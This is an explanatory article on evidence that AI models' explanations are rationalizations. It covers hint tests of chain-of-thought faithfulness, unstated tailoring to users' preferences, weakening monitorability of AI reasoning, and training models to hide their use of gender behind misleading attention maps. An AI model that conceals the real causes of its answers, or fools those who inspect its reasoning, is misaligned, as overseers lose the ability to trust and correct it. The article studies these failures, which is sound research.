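# What Internal Evidence Can Show That a Model's Explanation Is a Rationalization

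## What it means to call a model's explanation a rationalization

In research on AI systems, a rationalization is an explanation that gives reasons that did not produce the model's answer and leaves out what did. The charge is common because large language models (programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece) will give reasons for almost anything on request. Users rely on those reasons when deciding whether to trust an answer, and developers read them for signs of misbehaviour. Both uses depend on the reasons having something to do with how the model reached its answer, so researchers have begun to compare explanations with measurements of what happens inside the model. Some conclude that a model "saw" the truth and ignored it, or that it "saw" the truth and said something else, which are different claims that need different evidence.

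Suppose a user shows a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, a picture of a blue banana and asks what colour the fruit is. The model answers "yellow". When the user asks why, it writes that it looked at the colour of the fruit. This kind of wrong answer is familiar. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten such models 493 pictures of objects in altered colours. In the model's final scores, the colour in the picture scored higher than the usual colour on 58% of the pictures for the weakest model and 96% for the strongest. On the rest, the usual colour scored higher. This failure, in which the model answers from what is typical although the image shows otherwise, is called prior override. The study dealt only with answers, so the model's explanation here is invented, though it is an ordinary example of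 what a model might write.

### How the answer and the explanation come about

The vision encoder, the part of the model that handles pictures, cuts the image into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers that the rest of the model can process alongside text. The model also splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts them in a similar way. The result is one long sequence of image tokens and text tokens.

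This sequence passes through a stack of layers, between 28 and 80 of them in the models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested. At every layer the model holds an activation for each token, again a long list of numbers. Attention heads let one token draw on the activations of others, and the share that it draws from each is the attention weight. That is how information from the blue patches can reach the last word of the question. A second component of the layer, the feed-forward block, then transforms each token's activation on its own. Both components add their output to what is already there instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream:

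*activation after a layer = activation before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block*

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each vocabulary token a score, or logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the total of the results turns them into probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. If the logit for "yellow" is one higher than the logit for "blue", "yellow" is about 2.7 times as probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one.

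The model produces its explanation the same way it produced the answer "yellow", by predicting tokens. It can draw on the picture, the question, its own answer and what it learned in training about how people justify judgements of colour. The explanation may describe the computation that produced "yellow", since the attention heads can still access the earlier activations, but nothing in the procedure requires it to. "I looked at the colour of the fruit" is a likely continuation whether or not the colour of the fruit affected the answer.

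A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can help produce the answer, because its tokens are already in the sequence when the model predicts the answer. But it may also have no effect, if the activations favoured one answer from the start and the text merely gives reasons for it.

Researchers study this process in two main ways. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the colour in the picture, from the model's activations. Or they can intervene by changing the activations during a run to see whether the output changes.

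### Errors, confabulations and lies

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of an explanation that readers easily confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to its audience, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what produced the answer, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) applies the second idea to chains of thought, defining faithfulness as the extent to which the steps in the text correspond to the mechanisms the model actually used. A model's explanations are likely to be more plausible than faithful, because human writing contains many examples of acceptable reasons but no correct reports on that model's own computation.

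Rationalization is a failure of faithfulness, so it differs from faults in the answer itself. If a model sees a picture of a blue banana and says the banana is yellow, the answer is wrong whatever explanation follows. But if the model explains that it said "yellow" because bananas usually are, the explanation is faithful. A model can also rationalize a correct answer, for example by taking it from a leaked answer key and then presenting a derivation it didn't use. Neglect of evidence, such as failing to use the blue in the picture, is a fault in how the model reached its answer. So is sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. A sycophantic model that writes "I went with your suggestion" is not rationalizing, because it has reported the real reason for its answer.

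Confabulation and lying do concern the explanation. People confabulate when they construct an account of their reasons from general ideas about what would be reasonable, without access to the real causes and without intending to deceive. Because the term describes how an explanation was produced, a confabulated explanation can still be correct by luck. People lie when they assert something they believe is false in order to mislead, so an inaccurate explanation is not necessarily a lie.

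Some researchers use "rationalization" more narrowly. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) studies it as part of motivated reasoning, in which a model's chain of thought gives arguments for an answer that was fixed in advance. The wider definition also covers explanations that come after the answer, like the one about the banana, and does not require a motive.

People also rationalize in this wider sense. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that we may have little or no direct introspective access to our higher-order cognitive processes. Subjects were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced their response, sometimes unaware of the response itself, and sometimes aware of both but not of the link between them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that these subjects explained themselves by relying on general theories about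 what causes what and naming a cause that seemed plausible. In the best-known example, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right and to cite its quality as the reason, and none mentioned its position.

How much this proves about introspection is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a re-examination of the stocking study, argues that the usual sceptical readings fail to identify what introspection is properly about. A shopper may well report correctly what she noticed and thought, and still be wrong about what decided her choice. Only the possibility of that error matters for the question here.

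In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no empirical research programme had continued its work. They ran an experiment on what they call choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice the switch and gave reasons anyway, some of which fit only the face they had rejected. Unlike the stocking study, this design can show that a stated reason didn't produce the choice without relying on a theory of introspection. If a participant says she chose a face for its earrings, but the face she originally chose had none, earrings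 cannot have been the reason.

### Six claims in one accusation

Calling the banana model's explanation a rationalization can involve up to six claims. In this example, the information at issue is the fruit's blue color.

1. The model encoded the information: some stated method can recover the blue from its activations.
2. The model used it: changing the encoded blue changes what the model does.
3. The model treated it as true: it represented this banana as being blue, which is more than registering that blue occurs somewhere in the input.
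4. The explanation contradicts the information or omits it.
5. Something that the explanation omits produced the answer. The obvious candidate is the association between bananas and yellow.
6. The mismatch served to mislead.

For an explanation to be a rationalization, claims 4 and 5 must both be true. The explanation must misreport or omit the blue, and something it does not mention must have produced the answer. Anyone who has the picture can check claim 4 by reading the explanation. Claim 5 takes an experiment, which must show that the stated reason contributed nothing to the answer. If the stated and unstated reasons both contributed, the explanation is incomplete, which is a milder fault. Claim 1 is not needed. Suppose the vision encoder had lost the colour, so that no later activation held any trace of blue. The model could still have answered from habit and then written that it had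 looked at the fruit. Its explanation would be a rationalization even though the model never "saw" the blue.

Saying that the model "saw but ignored" the blue requires claim 1 and that the evidence did not decide the answer. The description can apply equally to a model that answers "yellow" without giving an explanation. But "ignored" is often too strong a word. The blue in the picture may have raised the logit of "blue" considerably and still left it just below that of "yellow". Claim 2 would then be true. The model would have used the evidence, but a stronger association would have outweighed it.

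"Saw but lied" is the most demanding charge. It requires that the model encoded the blue (claim 1), treated the banana as blue (claim 3), wrote an explanation at odds with that (claim 4), and that the mismatch served to mislead (claim 6). Claim 5 can be false, because the charge doesn't depend on what produced the answer. It depends mostly on claims 3 and 6, and a successful probe for colour supports neither. A model that reads "some people believe the Earth is flat" also encodes something about a flat Earth, whether or not it treats the Earth as flat, and researchers disagree about the standard for saying that a model believes something. A false sentence shows that the mismatch served to mislead only if the falsehood depends in some way on its effect on the reader. A model that writes the same sentence about every fruit, to every user and with nothing to gain, shows no sign of this dependence.

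### The hint test

Claim 5 is hard to test on the banana because nobody planted the association with yellow and nobody can easily remove it. The hint test avoids this problem by supplying the unmentioned cause, much as the choice-blindness experimenter supplies the wrong photograph. The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how they put biasing features into prompts, for instance by giving the answers in the worked examples a positional pattern or by attributing a suggested answer to an authority. Models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks shifted in line with these features, but their chains of thought did not mention them.

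Young's own version runs as follows. The model answers a multiple-choice question without any hint. It then answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model did not choose C the first time and does choose it the second time, the hint counts as having influenced it. All other pairs drop out. A second language model then reads the chain of thought from the run with the hint and judges whether it openly relies on the hint. The result is a simple fraction:

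*faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers*

Mirtaheri and Belkin call an answer "motivated" when the model switches to the hinted option, "resistant" when it keeps a different answer of its own, and "aligned" when it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. The first run, without the hint, is essential because motivated and aligned answers look the same, and the reasoning text may not show which is which. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) likewise counts a model as relying on a hint only if adding the hint moves the answer towards it. That study uses the correct answer as the hint because a model seldom reaches a particular wrong answer unprompted, so a match with a wrong hint would reveal the hint's influence without any need to read the reasoning.

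Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, used six kinds of hint to apply the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Newer models appear to acknowledge hints more often. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 questions and found 10,276 answers influenced by a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of hint, at 35.5% for a hint about the model's own supposed earlier answer and 79.4% for one presented as unauthorized access to the answer key. The number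 of parameters active per token explained almost none of the variation between models.

A faithfulness rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so the higher figures can't be read as progress since 2025. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues had put at 39%, and got 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7% under a different judging procedure, which searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

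Young also suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it, but the evidence supports this conclusion less well. Keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final responses to the user. Final responses leave out most of the preceding reasoning anyway, so a keyword count cannot show whether the hint was suppressed or just left out for brevity.

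Researchers can also disagree about what an admission should contain. A chain of thought can mention that the user is a sceptic and give only sceptical arguments without stating that the answer is being tailored. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a chain of thought as an admission only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer. They tested 15 open-weight models on prompts that revealed a user's preference, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as an e-mail thread. All 15 stated the decision less often when the preference came through the tool, and less often when they had to infer it from raw material than when a summary stated it. For every model, answers that followed the preference without such an admission were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with the tool.

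Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how it had shaped the answer. The gap in unstated tailoring between tools and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because unstated tailoring became more common with user messages. These results suggest that unstated tailoring is not only a reporting habit, since an instruction should correct such a habit.

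*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It gave eleven models hints that took some working out, and the models tended to write down that work even when they didn't need to. This agrees with a view from earlier research, reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer.

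### What behaviour can establish

A hint test that finds an effect shows that the hint mattered, but not which answers it affected. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. A run without the hint cannot settle this for a single response, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an answer can flip between two runs by chance. Removing the randomness does not help, because any change to the prompt can shift a few probabilities and so change the text that follows, even if the hint has no bearing on the answer. Young's count of influenced answers is open to this objection because it rests on one run with each hint and one without.

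Bürger and colleagues work with rates instead. Let *p₁* be the probability that the model gives a certain answer when a piece of information is in the prompt, and *p₀* the probability when it is not. Where *p₁* is the larger, the share of those answers that the information influenced is at least

*R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁*

If a laboratory value raises a model's rate of correct diagnoses from 0.5 to 1, *R* is 0.5. The true share of diagnoses influenced by the value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, because the model may have relied on it even in runs where other evidence would have been enough. Nobody can say which individual diagnoses it influenced.

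They applied the measure to a difficult task, diagnosing thyroid disease, using up to 2,000 chains of thought from Qwen3-8B for each version of a prompt. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. The model had not settled on its answer beforehand, since it gave that answer with a probability below 1% without a chain of thought. They also kept the reasoning from a prompt without the entry for sex or thyroxine, and added the entry only at the point where the answer had settled. This reproduced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so most of the influence must have worked through the reasoning.

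That result is evidence against the view that a model's written reasoning is trustworthy whenever the model needs it to reach an answer. Bürger and colleagues add that the reasoning here cannot be rationalization, by which they mean arguing for an answer already computed. On the wider definition the case is less clear, but "incomplete" seems a better description. The written reasoning helped produce the diagnosis, but something never presented as a reason also influenced it.

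Behavioural evidence is less useful for the remaining claims. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a remark by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. Consistency would be enough for many purposes if the text stayed informative, but it may not. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. The research behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some of them were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

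The banana example gives a reason to examine a model's activations even if every chain of thought were candid. If a researcher shows the model the blue banana and then an ordinary one, and it answers "yellow" both times, that is good evidence that the colour in the picture did not decide the answer. But the vision encoder may have lost the blue at the outset, or the blue may have survived to the last layer and been a fraction of a logit too weak to change the answer. These two cases produce the same output but different activations.

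## Attention maps and activation maps

A heat map is the easiest kind of internal evidence to collect. While a model answers the question about the blue banana, a researcher records a number for each image patch, converts the numbers to colours and lays them over the picture. The two common kinds are attention maps, which show attention weights, and activation maps, which show the regions that raised the model's score for a particular output. Whether a highlighted banana is evidence that the model looked at the fruit, or that it saw the blue, depends on what the numbers measure. Some recent claims that models see the evidence but still answer wrongly rest largely on such maps.

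### What an attention weight measures

An attention head starts by computing the weights. It derives a query vector *q* from the token that is collecting information and a key vector *k* from each token it can draw on. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score. The softmax function, the same exponentiate-and-divide step that turns logits into probabilities, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

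*αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)*

Here *αᵢⱼ* is the weight of token *j* for token *i*, and *d* is the number of entries in a key vector. The head also transforms each token's activation *x* into a new vector *f(x)*. Its output for token *i* is the weighted sum of these vectors:

*yᵢ = αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + αᵢ₂ f(x₂) + … + αᵢₙ f(xₙ)*

An attention map shows only the attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that the output depends just as much on the transformed vectors those weights multiply, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing.

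Suppose the last token of the banana question attends to three tokens: a full stop, the word "colour" and a patch of blue peel. The numbers below are invented, and real vectors have far more than two entries.

| Token | Score | Weight | Transformed vector | Weight × vector | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 1.95 | 0.70 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.07, 0.07) | 0.10 |
| "colour" | 0.69 | 0.20 | (1, 2) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 |
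| Blue patch | 0 | 0.10 | (6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 |

The head's output is (0.87, 0.47). On an attention map, the full stop would look seven times as important as the blue patch, but the patch contributes about six times as much to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a language model from 2018. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages, and that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through the model and found that the larger the weight on the marker, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. This supports the idea that a head puts its weight on the marker when no token has useful information, since the weights must still add up to one.

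For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and the lengths of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around their average. An attention map is therefore badly misleading about separators and punctuation, but much less so about ordinary words. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector corrects most of this error, but the length does not show what the vector contains. A long vector from the blue patch could carry information about the fruit's shape, texture or position and nothing about its colour.

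### The dispute over attention as explanation

The main dispute about attention maps dates from 2019 and concerns an older kind of model built on a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. In these models, a single attention layer computed a weighted sum of the network's outputs for each word, and the model made its prediction from the resulting vector. Each text had one set of weights, and researchers often printed the text with the heavily weighted words highlighted, as if these were the reasons for the prediction.

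Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the highlighted words were the reasons for a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To test the first condition, they measured how sensitive the prediction was to each word (its gradient) and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared these rankings with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

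Agreement between attention and gradients averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class of text. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, agreement rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent network was mixing information from different words. After the network has read a whole review, its result for the word "waste" may include information from every other word, so a large weight at that position may not be a weight on "waste" alone.

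For the second test, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. Often the prediction barely changed, even where one word had originally held most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, which for classification meant within 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had given a large weight to "waste". The search moved that weight to "was", and the model's score for the review stayed at 0.01. Since the two words cannot both be mainly responsible, Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting either would mislead. They found such alternative weights for many texts in every dataset. One exception was hospital notes for patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determine the prediction and moving the weight away from them did change it.

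Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. In one set of models, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Zeroing the largest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect how much each sentence matters. But zeroing the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. This is probably partly because of redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

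They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention weights identified the most important items, removing items in order of weight should change the decision after few removals. This order needed fewer removals than a random order, but ordering by gradient often needed fewer still. In ten of the sixteen models that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test documents. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's suspicion.

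Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied directly to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from substitute weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and searched for new weights separately for each text, which gave the search a great deal of freedom. An average film review in their data has 179 words, which the model reduces to a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same number. The search did not show that any trained model would produce such weights, and the existence of another explanation does not necessarily make the first one false.

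Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced the models to weight all words equally. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. Attention contributed almost nothing to those models' performance and its weights could not explain much, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. On the hospital notes of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's substitutes looked less remarkable.

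In a third test, they gave fixed weights to a much simpler model that sees each word in isolation. If a recurrent model's learned weights were arbitrary, they should not help a different model. The table gives the resulting F1 scores on hospital notes about diabetes and anaemia, on single sentences from film reviews and on whole reviews.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences | Reviews |
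|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights worked better than those the simple model learned for itself, so they do contain information about which words matter. The adversarial weights in the last row came from a fourth experiment, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire model to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words:

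*loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights*

A larger *λ* puts more pressure on the weights to differ. On whole film reviews, one adversarial model matched the original's accuracy even though its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. As the table shows, though, adversarial weights were usually poor guides for the simple model. The exception was anaemia, where the adversarial weights had stayed closer to the originals.

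In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) then showed that a developer could exploit this freedom. During training, they penalised any attention weight on words that a model was not supposed to use, such as "he" and "she" when predicting someone's occupation. The models learned to put very little weight on these words but still depended on them, and lost little accuracy. Some passed the information through neighbouring words, while others made the vectors of the forbidden words longer, so that a tiny weight was enough. People who saw the resulting attention maps believed that a gender-biased model did not use gender.

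These results are compatible. Learned attention weights are usually informative about which inputs matter, but they do not uniquely determine the prediction and need not show what the model relies on. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

### Models with many heads and layers

Today's language and vision-language models are transformers, and the early experiments do not apply to them directly. Serrano and Smith warned that their results might not hold for models with several attention heads. The concern about mixing still applies, and is probably more serious, because a transformer mixes tokens at every layer, whereas a recurrent classifier mixed the words once before its single attention layer. By layer 20, the activation at the position of a blue patch may contain information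 about the rest of the picture. In a vision-language model, the vision encoder has usually mixed the patches before the language model receives them.

Information can also reach the answer by routes that a map of one layer does not show. Suppose a head at layer 10 copies information about the peel's blue colour to the word "fruit" in the question. A head at layer 20 can then copy it from "fruit" to the last token without attending to the picture. A dark patch on a late attention map is therefore poor evidence that the model did not use that part of the picture.

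Researchers usually average the weights over all heads in a layer to get a single map, which can also hide the head that matters. If one head out of 32 puts a weight of 0.64 on the blue patch and the others put none, the average is only 0.02.

Two recent studies of text models show how little these averages can reveal about behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, from January 2026, examined instructions not to use a particular word, and compared cases in which the model obeyed with cases in which it failed, at the point where the model either used the word or avoided it. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. According to the study, attention weights are a "routing" signal and do not directly indicate whether a model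 uses the information.

The other study, *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), compared five kinds of intervention on a model whose behaviour was breaking down. In 36 matched cases, the intervention that attracted the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. Only one intervention had an effect, and it attracted less attention. Attention appeared to track how surprising the wording was. The sample is small, and both studies averaged attention over heads, so a few heads may still have distinguished the cases. But most attention maps of current models also average over heads.

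Attention weights support only a fairly narrow reading. A weight close to zero means a head took almost nothing directly from that position, unless the vector there is exceptionally long. A large weight means the head could have taken something, but finding out what it took and whether this affected the answer requires other methods.

### Grad-CAM

Activation maps come closer to the answer because they start from the score of a particular output. The best-known method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017 for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of grids, or channels. A channel *Aᵏ* records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each location in the image. Grad-CAM first measures how much the score *y* for an output would rise if the values in the channel rose slightly, and averages this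 over all *Z* locations in the grid:

*wₖ = (1/Z) × sum over all locations of ∂y/∂Aᵏ*

It then adds up the channels, each multiplied by its *wₖ*, and replaces negative results with zero:

*heat at a location = max(0, w₁A¹ + w₂A² + … )*

Researchers usually apply this to the last convolutional layer and stretch the coarse grid to the size of the picture.

The heat on a map shows where a score came from, but not which property of that place produced it. Suppose a model answers "yellow" for an image of a blue banana, and a researcher asks for the map of "yellow". One channel responds to the shape of a banana and raises the score for "yellow", so its *w* is 0.5. Another responds to blue and lowers the score, so its *w* is −0.3. On the fruit, the shape channel has the value 4 and the blue channel 3, so the heat there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1, and the map highlights the fruit. Someone who sees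 the map next to the explanation "I looked at the colour of the fruit" might take it as confirmation, even though the model answered "yellow" because of the shape and despite the colour.

Some activation maps fail an even more basic requirement, which is that they depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the learned parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and comparing the maps before and after. A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, so that there was no real connection between image and label to learn. A map that looks the same after either change cannot be explaining what the network had learned. Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper and more attractive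 pictures, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects in the image, much as an edge detector would, and they kept doing so even after the upper layers were randomized.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. It shows that Grad-CAM responds to what the network has learned, but a map can do that and still be easy to misread, as in the banana example.

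*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), proves a more general limit on methods that assign each input feature a share of the output. If such a method is complete and linear, then for model classes as rich as neural networks, it can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small change in a feature would raise or lower the output. A method is complete if the shares add up to the model's output minus its output on a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate shares. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

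Suppose, for example, that a model's score depends only on the brightness of one patch. The score is 0 when the patch is black, rises to 3 at half brightness and falls to 1 at full brightness. For a fully bright patch, completeness requires a share of 1. Darkening the patch slightly would raise the score, although a reader would expect a positive share to mean that the score would fall. Another model could have the same share and the opposite slope, so the share alone cannot show whether slight darkening would raise or lower the score.

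Grad-CAM is neither complete nor linear, so the theorems do not cover it, but this does not prove that it answers such questions reliably. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. For the banana, one could recolour the fruit in small steps from blue to yellow and record how the logits change.

Researchers have since extended Grad-CAM from classifiers to vision-language models. One method, AGLA (2025), uses it to find the parts of a picture relevant to a question, masks the rest and combines the model's outputs for the original and masked pictures. In a comparison on eight models, AGLA raised the share of exactly correct answers by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points. Grad-CAM is therefore useful for locating evidence, which is a more modest purpose than explaining an answer.

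### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

The comparison comes from *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which makes the most detailed case that vision-language models find the right evidence and then fail to use it. The study used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the part of the picture that contains the answer. Most of the tasks involve reading text, such as a total on a receipt, a line in a scanned document, a figure in an infographic or the lettering on a product.

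Liu and colleagues compared the attention weight per token on the picture with that on the text at each layer. The early layers put most of their weight on the text. Image tokens received less weight per token than text tokens throughout, but their share grew in the deeper layers. The deeper layers also concentrated on small regions of the picture, usually the ones inside the boxes. This happened even when the model answered wrongly, a pattern they call "seeing but not believing". In one example, the deep layers attended to the correct part of a picture of a Logitech product, but the model gave an answer involving a "nano receiver", probably because "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in its training data.

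To measure how well attention locates the evidence, they calculated the chance that a patch inside the box has a higher weight than a patch outside it. Guessing would give 50%. They used about 100 example questions to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes, then averaged the weights over those layers. Across six models, the result was between 79% and 85%, compared with 51% to 73% for the early half of the layers. So attention in well-chosen deep layers locates relevant regions well, though not precisely, since it still gives the outside patch the higher weight in roughly one pair in five.

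They then used the attention maps to alter the picture. After removing isolated bright patches and smoothing the map, they darkened each pixel according to how little attention it had received:

*new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5 × attention score) × old pixel*

Regions keep their full brightness at a score of 1 and lose half of it at a score of 0. The models then answered the question again from the altered picture. Exact matches rose by 5.67 points on average over eight models and four tasks, and by 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which gained the most.

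That largest gain came from highlighting regions that another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had attended to, so it is not evidence that a model can benefit from its own attention. Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention for the two LLaVA-NeXT models and the two InternVL3.5 models because, for technical reasons, they could not extract those models' own. The four remaining models used their own attention and also improved fairly consistently, by 4.6 to 6.5 points.

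However, Liu and colleagues changed the instructions when they highlighted the pictures, telling the models to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction alone could increase exact matches on tasks where the answer is usually text in the picture. They also tried asking the models to focus on the relevant evidence in an unaltered picture, which made little difference to exact matches. But that prompt did not restrict the models to words from the picture, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the highlighting.

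Even if all of it did, the gain would not show that the models had recognized the evidence the first time. A model might read a receipt total of 18.50 as 13.50. Its deep layers may put most of their attention weight on the right line, because the word "total" and the layout identify it, while the vision encoder fails to distinguish the 8 from a 3. Darkening the rest of the receipt changes the encoder's input, so the encoder may then represent the digit more clearly. In that case, highlighting would have corrected the model's perception, and "not believing" would be the wrong description of the original error.

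One of the robustness tests gives this possibility some support. Highlighting also helped when Liu and colleagues added heavy noise to the pictures, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's exact matches on one task by 16.4 points at a noise level of 60%. Noise makes a picture harder to see, so an improvement from highlighting doesn't show that the model had already seen what it needed.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not capture everything about how a model locates evidence, and suggest gradient maps and probes as complements. Their central observation still rules out the simple theory that models answer wrongly because they usually attend to the wrong part of the picture. The errors must often arise later, when the model has to recognize what is in the right place or use that information.

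### The altered Audi logo

Counting tasks make it easier to tell looking from recognizing. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The main experiment tested five of the strongest models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They counted perfectly on the unaltered pictures but were right on only 17.05% of the altered ones, averaged over seven kinds of task. In 75.70% of cases, they gave the answer that would be right for the familiar version. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later that year, did similarly badly. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so these rates describe past models, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' tests with recoloured objects show that prior override persists.

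In an appendix to the paper, Vo and colleagues examine attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model with public parameters. They mapped the answer token's last-layer attention weights onto the image. Attention was diffuse in earlier layers and gradually settled on the relevant objects. One image shows a car with an Audi logo that has five overlapping circles instead of four. In the last layer, the model attends strongly to all five circles, but it answers "4". Vo and colleagues take this, together with their other experiments, as strong evidence that such models can detect the correct information but that memorized knowledge sways the answer.

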